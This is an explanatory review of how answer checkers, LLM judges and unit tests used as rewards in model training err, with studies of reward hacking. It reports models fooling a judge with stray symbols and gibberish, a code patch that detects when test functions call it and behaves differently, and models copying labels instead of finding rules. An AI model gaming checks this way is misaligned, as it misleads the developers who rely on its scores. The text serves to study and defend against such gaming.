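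| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics models | 95.2% |
| Three-step cascade: exact string, number, algebra | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting for typeset mathematics | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, setting for plain expressions | 53.8% |

The two settings of the Math-Verify library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the errors under the default setting. For example, a full stop or a line break after "½" was enough to cause a rejection. The cascade never wrongly rejected a rewrite that it processed, but it crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of all rewrites.

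The simplest checker ranked first partly because Xin scored each one only on the kinds of rewriting it is meant to handle. The string normaliser is not meant to recognise unreduced fractions, so rejecting all 2,062 of them did not lower its score. The percentages are also not error rates on real answers, since models produce some rewritings more often than others. They do show that a mathematics score means little unless it is reported with the checker and its settings. Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard when it switched to Math-Verify, according to its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025).

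The audit also found that the cascade accepts some wrong answers because it allows two numbers to differ by one part in 10,000. For example, it accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. Xin tested it with answers that were off by one. It rejected all of them when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when the reference was 10,000 or more. A tighter relative tolerance would only raise that threshold. At one part in a million, 1,000,001 would still pass for 1,000,000.

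### Asking a model about the rejected answers

Rules rarely accept an ordinary wrong answer, so most of their errors are correct answers that they reject. A hybrid grader therefore applies the rules first, accepts any answer that passes, and sends the rest to an LLM judge.

An LLM judge used alone can do worse than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi report measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. The LLM judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones. Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of these two error rates, was 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

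Huang and colleagues tested several small judges both ways, using Math-Verify for the rules. The table shows averages over their four datasets, again for answers from the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model alone | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Math-Verify, then DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model | 98.0% | 95.7% |
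| general-verifier alone | 99.1% | 97.2% |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 99.1% | 98.8% |

DeepSeek's small model is an ordinary reasoning model given only a grading prompt. Used alone, it missed nearly a quarter of the correct answers, including some simple matches that its long reasoning got wrong. It still helped as a second stage because the rules had already handled the simple cases. The other judge, general-verifier, is about the same size, but its developers trained it to compare answers.

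The arithmetic of the hybrid is simple. It rejects a correct answer only if both stages do:

false rejection rate of the hybrid = rules' rate × share of those errors that the judge repeats

Math-Verify rejected 7.1% of correct answers, and general-verifier failed to recover 14% of those. Multiplying these rates gives a combined rejection rate of 1.0%, close to the 1.2% that the study measured.

False acceptances, by contrast, add up, because the hybrid passes every wrong answer that the rules pass, plus any that the judge passes afterwards. About 17 of every 100 answers that Math-Verify rejected were correct. Based on the reported precision and recall, DeepSeek's small model would pass about 8 of those 17, along with about 4 of the 83 wrong answers.

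### Training with a hybrid

A wrong verdict matters more if developers use it as a reward. In the training method that both Huang's and Xu's groups used, a model writes several answers to each problem and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward for that problem) / standard deviation of those rewards

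Suppose two of eight answers are correct. If the verifier accepts both, each has an advantage of about +1.7 and the six wrong ones have about −0.6. If it rejects one of the correct answers, that answer gets about −0.4, the same as the wrong ones, and training makes it less likely. If it rejects both, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Xu and colleagues found that this was common early in training. The rules accepted no answer for 50% of the problems, but according to LLM judges only 35% had no correct answer.

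Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, once with Math-Verify alone and once with a hybrid that added DeepSeek's small model. The hybrid run averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0 for rules alone and 41.0 before training. The hybrid run took 25.7% longer to train, but training longer with rules alone did not match its score.

Xu and colleagues built their own second-stage verifier, TinyV, by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model (training it further for a narrower job) on 159,000 labelled examples. TinyV added only 6% to the time per training step. One likely reason it takes less time than DeepSeek's model is that it outputs just "True" or "False", whereas DeepSeek's model writes out its reasoning first. A version of TinyV that reasoned first trained models about as well, but a run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

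| Study | Training data | Second-stage judge | Rules alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | DeepscaleR (mathematics) | DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | general-verifier | 58.7 | 60.6 |
| Huang and colleagues | WebInstruct-Verified (science) | general-verifier | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Big-Math (mathematics) | TinyV | 51.8 | 54.5 |

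The science row gives results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the other rows give averages over several mathematics benchmarks. The largest gain in these rows is in science, where Math-Verify's recall was only 47%.

The gains are consistent but small, and most of TinyV's average gain comes from one benchmark. On HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues assembled from questions whose answers rules tend to reject, the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Of the other three scores, one rose by a point, one rose by less than a point, and one fell by about a point. Xu and colleagues also chose training problems on which the rules had wrongly rejected answers, so a typical dataset would probably benefit less.

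Better verdicts may add so little because this kind of training tolerates many errors if they are random. Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, found that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

### A verifier that training learned to fool

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Huang and colleagues discovered this when they tried to improve their hybrid by fine-tuning DeepSeek's small model on about 20,000 examples of correct grading. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%, which made it the better second stage by these measures.

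They then used the more accurate verifier in training, and had GPT-4o grade a sample of 1,000 problems at each checkpoint to see whether the reward still tracked true accuracy. It did for about 450 steps. After that, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell and the model's benchmark scores collapsed. The best checkpoint before the collapse averaged 55.6, only slightly above the 55.0 for rules alone. In the run with the original, less accurate verifier, the reward and GPT-4o's grades did not diverge in this way.

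The model had found answers that were not mathematics but that the verifier passed. Most were a single punctuation mark or a long run of meaningless characters. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the model's answer was a single symbol. The verifier filled in the missing answer from the reference, described the model's answer as a set containing 0.3, and passed it on the grounds that a set with one number in it is equivalent to that number.

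The same fine-tuned verifier also failed on other data. On a second mathematics dataset, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's grades near step 400, and the trained model scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. On science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the trained model scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training.

### Which judges are easiest to fool

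Huang and colleagues compared verifiers on 471 problems by replacing the model's answer with text that contained no answer. They used 13 kinds of text, including stray symbols, gibberish, bare assertions that the answer is correct, and imitations of instructions to the grader. The table shows how often each type of verifier passed such text, averaged over the 13 kinds.

| Type of verifier | Number tested | Average share of non-answers passed |
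|---|---|---|
| General or mathematical models, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | 8 | 1.6% to 23.7% |
| General or mathematical models, 32 to 72 billion parameters | 4 | 1.2% to 12.0% |
| Fine-tuned to grade, writes out reasoning | 2 | 7.7% and 18.8% |
| Fine-tuned to grade, outputs only a verdict | 2 | 0.1% and 0.4% |

Some results were much worse than the averages. One small mathematical model passed 77.9% of the non-answers that claimed to be correct and offered a vague justification. Larger models passed fewer non-answers, but training on mathematics seemed to make models pass more. Qwen2.5-Math-72B passed 12.0% of the non-answers overall, ten times the rate of the general model of the same size. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's small model for grading raised its rate from 12.3% to 18.8%, even though it made the model more accurate on ordinary answers.

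That 12.3% is also a reason for caution about the successful hybrid run, which used the checking model before fine-tuning. The checking model had weaknesses that the model being trained did not exploit. Huang and colleagues suspect that model was too weak to do so, in which case a stronger one might.

The two verifiers that output only "correct" or "incorrect", both versions of a system called xVerify, held up far better. Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, when a verifier writes out its reasoning, a misleading answer can steer that reasoning and so influence the verdict, as in the case of the set containing 0.3. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Second, training only on verdicts may teach a model to ignore features of the text that don't affect correctness.

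The larger xVerify, which goes straight to the verdict, recovered 78% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. A DeepSeek model more than twice its size, which wrote out its reasoning first, recovered 59%. Writing out the steps should also help a judge, since it can then convert 45° to π/4 before comparing them, but at least on this data, skipping the steps did not reduce accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also used the larger xVerify in a training run. The reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades up to step 550, about 100 steps after the fine-tuned reasoning verifier had failed. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because both verdict-only verifiers come from one family with its own training data. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same examples with and without written reasoning.

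### Stronger judges and harder answers

The verifiers in these experiments were small even for their time. Huang and colleagues mostly used models of up to 7 billion parameters because a verifier has to grade very many answers during training. Larger and newer judges make fewer ordinary errors. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade short answers to Olympiad-level problems, and reports that the model's verdicts are nearly identical to human graders' verdicts.

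Aggarwal and colleagues compared a strong LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, with the rule-based checker Math-Verify on matrices, piecewise functions and other complicated answers. They sampled 200 cases in which the two disagreed, half accepted only by o3 and half accepted only by Math-Verify, and had two people label each one. In the 168 cases where the two people agreed, o3 was right 94% of the time and Math-Verify 6%. These figures don't measure either checker's overall accuracy, because the sample contains only disagreements.

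Math-Verify both rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones. Its published precision and recall imply that it passed 93 of the 168 answers, and that 88 of those were wrong. The near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues found on simpler answers may not carry over to complicated ones, although this sample was deliberately balanced and so cannot show how common such false acceptances are.

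The same group then trained one small model with three verifiers. The scores are averages over several mathematics and science benchmarks, and the model scored 13.3 before training.

| Verifier | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on complicated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

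The choice of verifier made little difference when answers were numerical. When answers were complicated, the model learned little from Math-Verify, and training with general-verifier left it worse than before, even though general-verifier had matched human judgments on 83% of the 168 disputed cases. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. Alternatively, the model may have learned to exploit general-verifier, which Huang and colleagues found easy to fool.

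### What a hybrid recovers and what it exposes

A hybrid recovers correct answers that the rules reject, but it can't catch wrong answers that the rules accept. If the first stage passes 10,001 for 10,000, the answer never reaches the judge. Developers have to fix such errors in the rules.

The rules don't protect against non-answers either. A stray symbol or a line of gibberish fails the rules, so the hybrid sends it to the judge, which alone decides whether to reward it. If a model in training starts to produce mostly non-answers, the hybrid is only as reliable as its judge is on such text. Measuring precision before training cannot detect this problem, because the test answers came from a model that had never been rewarded for fooling the judge.

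A low initial error rate is therefore little reassurance. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) planted errors in a verifier to test their effect on training. In one experiment, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, the verifier passed any answer containing a certain word, and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a planted error worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

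Developers can accept some correct answers that a single rule-based checker would reject, without using an LLM judge. *CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model from Meta, describes accepting an answer if either of two rule-based checkers accepts it. One of them generates many equivalent forms of the submitted and reference answers and looks for a match. This method leaves no judge for a model to fool during training, but it accepts every wrong answer that either checker accepts, and it still needs a rule for every form it recognises.

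The risk is smaller when developers use a hybrid only to evaluate a finished model, because the model isn't trained on the hybrid's verdicts. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) does this for research-level problems, with a judge that reviews only the answers its algebra-based checker rejected. For training, Huang and colleagues recommend rules alone where the rules have both high precision and high recall. Otherwise, they recommend a hybrid, preferably with a judge that outputs only a verdict.

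## Passing a fixed check without doing the task

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a model in training learned to fool an LLM judge with stray symbols and gibberish. That method doesn't work on a fixed assertion, but a system can game one in another way. Many goals are hard to test in code, so developers check for something easier that usually goes along with the goal. An output can then pass the check without meeting the goal.

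### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels by the trains' features. In the smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

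The checker applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and passes it if every label comes out right. It can't compare the answer with a stored string, because the same rule can be written in many ways. Applying the answer avoids the false rejections that string comparison causes in mathematics, but the checker also passes an answer with no rule in it, such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which only copies the labels from the question.

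Models gave this kind of answer in two forms. On one puzzle, GPT-5 Mini listed the eastbound trains by name. On another, GPT-5 wrote something that looks like a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has one particular car, or another, and so on through the list. Because the answer identifies the cars by name and not by colour or size, it still amounts to a list of the eastbound trains.

The table shows results on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column adds the first two to give the score the original checker would report.

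| Model | Found a real rule | Used the shortcut | Score from the original checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 puzzle (0.4%) | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 puzzles (24%) | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 puzzles (7%) | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | none | 8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 puzzles (74%) | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 puzzles (3%) | 5% |
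| GPT-4o | 1% | none | 1% |

The original checker would rank GPT-5 Nano, which almost never found a rule, well above GPT-5. GPT-5 Mini also used the shortcut more often when it was allowed more reasoning. Almost no model used it on the 250 easiest puzzles.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcut to training against verifiers, because it never appeared in the models they classify as trained without verifiers. That comparison is weak evidence, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo models that did have this training never used the shortcut either. Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, once with the original checker and once with a repaired one, and scored both runs with both checkers. In the run with the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the original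 checker's score kept rising while the repaired checker's levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with the repaired checker, the gap stayed near zero.

### Why renaming the trains exposes the shortcut

The repaired checker applies the model's answer to a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red and the train still goes east. The rule about red cars mentions no names, so it labels the trains in the copy correctly. The list fails because the copy has no train0, and the disguised list fails because none of its cars are in the copy.

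This works because a train's name has no bearing on its direction. The two puzzles are logically identical, so an answer that explains the first must also explain the second. An answer that passes on only one must depend on the names. The model answers only once and never sees the copy. The repaired checker is still a fixed assertion, so no judge has to decide whether an answer is a "real" rule.

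Renaming only catches answers that depend on names, though. A model could describe every eastbound train by its full set of features, joined by "or". That answer would still pass after renaming, yet explain nothing. Catching it would take a limit on length or trains the model hasn't seen. Developers also have to know which details of a task are irrelevant before they can vary them. That is easy in a logic puzzle, the only kind of task Helff and colleagues tested, and harder in something like a customer's complaint.

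Checkers that match final answers in science and mathematics have a similar weakness. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that guess the right answer and then verify it, instead of deriving it. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the measured rate of such shortcuts in models from 2026 rose from 2.2% on easy benchmarks to 37.4% on the hardest. Whether these passes are false acceptances depends on the specification. An engineer who only needs the number may not care how the model found it, but a benchmark that is supposed to measure reasoning should not accept a guessed answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* conjectures that training on final answers encourages the habit, since a guess can earn a reward and giving up can't.

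### Tests that accept wrong programs

A wrong program passes its unit tests if none of their inputs exposes the mistake.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often a model could pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified without solving the issue. For each of 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 received the issue, the tests and part of the real fix, and tried to write patches that did this. Rajan then ran the passing patches beside the project's own fix to confirm that they behaved differently. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks (22.4%), and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% over three runs. One patch detected when the benchmark's test functions were calling it and behaved differently for them. Another worked only for the exact file names in the tests.

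The survey by Gupta and Joshi gives a figure of 28.5% from the first version of this audit, which counted three tasks where the supposedly wrong patch was the correct fix. Even 22.4% may be too high, because a patch can differ from the project's fix and still be valid. Sonnet 4 produced a patch that differed from the project's fix on an input mentioned in the issue for only 8.2% of the tasks.

An audit of this kind measures what a deliberate attacker can get past the tests, but ordinary submissions also include wrong patches that pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from 30 leading agents and lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that 26.8% of passing patches were wrong, based on new tests that the project's fix passes and the model's patch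 fails.

Stronger tests can again reject valid solutions. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues found that their new tests were tied to details of the project's own fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and had to revise or remove those tests. The figure from *SWE-Proof* may include some valid alternatives for the same reason.

### What weak tests do in training

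Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether rewarding wrong programs makes a model worse. The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 exercises, with the original tests as the reward in five runs and the generated tests in another five.

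The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. But on exercises outside the training set, scored with the generated tests, they finished 0.20 points behind (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), so there may be no difference. Both groups scored higher than the untrained model. The weak original tests therefore overstated progress but did not measurably reduce it.

Zhang argues that training did not teach the model to exploit the tests. Untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, and the weak tests accepted some of them. The share of rewarded programs that failed the generated tests stayed at about 15% throughout training. The model also did not settle on a single trick. For the exercise with the most persistent false acceptances, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong differed from one another.

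A single trick works on every train puzzle, but a gap in one exercise's tests doesn't help a model with the next exercise. This may be why models increasingly took a shortcut on the puzzles but not on the exercises, though both had weak checks. Scale could also matter, because Zhang used only small models and short exercises. Two other small models also showed no growth in false acceptances over 800 steps, although the experiment could have missed a modest rise in one of them.

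The generated tests also had faults. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the generated ones, and confirmed only 47.6% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of a bad test. For example, one exercise asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters, and its generated tests require the answer 0 for "Aaa", although the correct answer is 1. The expected values came from running a buggy reference solution.

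Developers can look for weak tests before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the generated ones. This share predicted which exercises would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of all such rewards came from 18 of the 250 exercises, so repairing the tests for a few exercises could remove much of the problem. The method needs a second set of tests for comparison. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) instead proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many generated outputs to find ones it wrongly accepts.

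### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

The train puzzles and the Python exercises differ in too many ways to show which kinds of error damage training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* isolates the cause by planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker. The task is to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

The experiments compare two kinds of error. A random error occurs with a fixed probability whatever the model writes, so the model can't learn to cause it. A triggerable error depends on some feature of the output, such as a word, that the model can learn to produce or avoid. The table shows the share of new problems that two models answered correctly after 500 training steps.

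| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
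| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo's 80.0% is an exception, at least within 500 steps. False acceptances that could be triggered did far more damage, but the two words had very different effects.

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of its answers and mostly still worked the problem out. Once nearly every answer contained the word, nearly all earned the same reward of 1, so the model had nothing to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising. When the word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of 79.637. These answers still earned a reward, so training reinforced the habit and accuracy collapsed.

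The study measures this difference with a quantity that it calls conditional advantage:

conditional advantage of a trigger = average true advantage of the answers that contain it

The true advantage is the one that a perfect verifier's rewards would give. If the result is positive, answers with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same problem. To test the idea, the experimenters trained OLMo with dozens of three-word trigger phrases. Four of the phrases showed the pattern.

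| Phrase that earns a reward | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau. "Reason step by" was common and associated with wrong answers, and the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers but half as common, and the model stopped using it before it could do harm.

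A checker that makes fewer errors at the start can do more damage. In another experiment, the checker accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It wrongly accepted a smaller range of answers than a checker that accepted near misses on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse, probably because the one-sided reward taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

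False rejections that a model could trigger were much less harmful, because avoiding the trigger earned no reward unless the answer was correct. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Occasionally using a perfect verifier helped with the false acceptances. With one on every tenth step, performance mostly improved late instead of plateauing, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

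### Which way a grader errs

Since false acceptances that a model can trigger do the most damage, it would help to know which graders tend to accept too much. Even among random errors, false acceptances and false rejections are not equally harmful. Gupta and Joshi report a code-generation experiment by Rad and colleagues in which two verifiers had the same Youden's J of 0.3. The model's final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 when there were no errors.

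Gupta and Joshi's survey attributes the direction of a grader's errors mainly to what it checks and who built it, not to whether it is code or a model.

There is good evidence on what graders check. Mathematical answer checkers, the train checker and the original MBPP tests are all fixed assertions. The mathematical checkers compare a response with one stored answer, and most of their errors are rejections of correct answers. The train checker and the original MBPP tests check only some consequences of a correct answer, so they also pass wrong answers that have the same consequences.

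Most of the evidence on whether it matters who built the grader comes from tests that models wrote. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed the project's own fix. The developers' original tests had made the opposite error by passing those wrong patches. But the two sets of tests differed in purpose as well as author, since Sonnet 4 was trying to make particular patches fail.

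Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a fairer comparison in *SWEPatchTest*. They had 12 AI systems write tests for the same 619 coding tasks and ran those tests on 82,579 patches, using the benchmarks' official tests to decide which patches were correct. Tests by GPT-5.6-sol rejected most wrong patches but also about half of the correct ones, whereas tests by Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced. In one task, a GPT-5.6-sol test required an error message for an empty setting, a requirement that wasn't in the issue. The table lists these results alongside those of three graders of mathematical answers from the survey.

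| Grader | Type | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | code | 89.6% | 100% |
| LLM judge on MATH-500 | model | 83.8% | 66.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | model | 60.8% | 98.0% |
| Tests written by GPT-5.6-sol | code | 50.2% | 88.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Opus 4.8 | code | 76.5% | 74.1% |

AceMath-7B-RM shows that a model can also err mainly by rejecting correct answers, although the wrong answers it graded were artificial corruptions and may have been easy to spot. The two sets of tests show that the balance between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones can depend on who wrote the tests, even when the tasks and the type of grader stay the same.

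The MATH-500 rows are harder to reconcile with the survey's conclusion. Only the judge accepted wrong answers, even though both graders checked the same thing. The difference must therefore come from the type of grader or its implementation.

The survey therefore gives good reason not to assume that a fixed assertion will err by rejecting correct answers, or a judge by accepting wrong ones. It doesn't establish that the choice between code and a model matters less than the other two factors, because Gupta and Joshi mostly compare studies that used different tasks and models, and "who built it" is broad enough to explain almost any exception. A direct test would have the same people build both types of grader for several criteria and run them on the same outputs.

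## EvalGen and rising human standards: when people change what they want

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a research tool that helps people build code checks and LLM judges for the same task and choose between them for each criterion. When its developers watched people use it, they saw the users' standards change as they worked, and they named this criteria drift.

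### How EvalGen chooses its checks

The user starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 uses the prompt to propose criteria in plain language, such as a limit on length. The user edits the list and decides whether code or an LLM judge should check each criterion. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each one, either Python functions or judge prompts, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs. Meanwhile, the user marks some outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those marks.

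It measures agreement with two rates. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that a check fails, or 1 − *a* in the earlier notation. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that it fails, or *r*. The alignment score is the harmonic mean of 1 − *a* and 1 − *r*:

alignment = 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) / [(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)]

A check that passes everything or fails everything scores zero.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that works without human input on the criteria. One task was to write product descriptions that leave out anything negative in the reviews. SPADE produced nine checks, which together caught 49% of the bad descriptions. EvalGen used 16 human grades and produced four checks, which caught 73%. To detect negative content, SPADE included a Python function that looked for phrases like "never order" and "disappointed", whereas EvalGen used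 an LLM judge. Each set of checks also wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions, so both needed further work. On a second task, involving medical calls, the tools tied, and each caught only a third of the bad outputs.

### Criteria that depend on the outputs

Nine practitioners experienced in building LLM products then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. In the sample task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Its prompt prohibited extracting hashtags. Six participants began by asking for suggested criteria, one by writing a criterion, and two by grading outputs.

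The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output in which an extracted entity wasn't a proper noun. After reading more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant, who noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", was no longer sure what the ban on hashtags covered and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

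Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. They also doubt that the criteria would stop changing with more time, because participants were adapting them to the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. The evidence for this is thin because the sessions were short and most participants worked on a task that somebody else had written. They may partly have been learning what the task was, which a product's owner would already know.

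Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, also found criteria drift among experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching, who wrote criteria before reading outputs and changed them afterwards. But the experts often wrote their factual criteria from the prompt alone, which suggests that people who know a subject can settle part of the standard before seeing any outputs.

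EvalGen's users preferred code for checking formatting, counts and required phrases, and LLM judges for fuzzier criteria. They were happy for EvalGen to select judge prompts based on their grades, but some wanted to read the Python functions and choose for themselves. They also trusted judges less because judges were harder to correct. One participant asked whether maintaining the checks over time would mean rerunning the whole process.

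The hashtag rule shows why people wanted to read the code. Two participants received the same function, which failed any output containing the character "#". One wanted "Nike" without the symbol, so the function matched their grades. The other did not want Nike extracted from a hashtag at all, and the function passed outputs they had rejected. More grading could not help, because every candidate function implemented the rule in the same wrong way. Anyone who reads the function can see the problem. A judge prompt that bans hashtags has the same ambiguity, but nobody can tell from the prompt which meaning the judge will apply.

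### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Standards can also change over months and across a large public. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Visitors can prefer one answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad. They learn the models' names only after voting. The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

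On average, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad". The table shows how the votes on a given pair changed over time.

| Measure | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "Both are bad", all frozen pairs | +1.71 |
| "Both are bad", same voter over time | +1.90 |
| "Both are bad", first votes of people who arrived later | +1.25 |
| Stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner, 2024 only | 0.00 |

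People rejected both answers more often, but when they chose one, they favoured the stronger model as often as before. The same voters, identified by network address, became harsher, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the shift. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, so they must have arrived with higher standards, perhaps from using better models elsewhere.

Harder questions could have the same effect. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts lowered the monthly rise only to 1.63 points, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. But the data do not include the prompts, so Chen and colleagues could not compare votes on identical questions. They also cannot tell whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting its flaws.

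The rise was similar across models, so it can be corrected for, whatever its cause. Suppose the "both are bad" rate on one model's pairs goes from 15% to 22% over five months. If the rate on frozen pairs without that model rises by 6 points over the same period, subtracting those 6 points leaves a rise of 1 point. Chen and colleagues did this for 18 models. Before the correction, the rate rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and 17 of the models would have seemed to be getting worse. Afterwards the average was 0.19, although three models still had a significant rise. The correction removes the effect of anything that affects all the pairs, including harder questions, so its success does not prove that the voters changed.

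Rising standards can also hide progress. An average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site rose slightly, from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

### What happens to an assertion and to a criterion

When the shop's manager decides that a good answer must also mention the receipt, the assertion that searches for "30 days" still passes replies that leave it out. Nothing in the code alerts anyone to the new requirement. But the code's history shows what the assertion required on any given day, so once the manager says when the new requirement began, the shop can list every reply that has wrongly passed since.

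An LLM judge is easier to update when answers can meet the new requirement in many different wordings. The manager adds "and tells the customer to bring the receipt" to the criterion and doesn't have to list the ways an answer might say so. A new word limit, however, takes one edit in either kind of grader.

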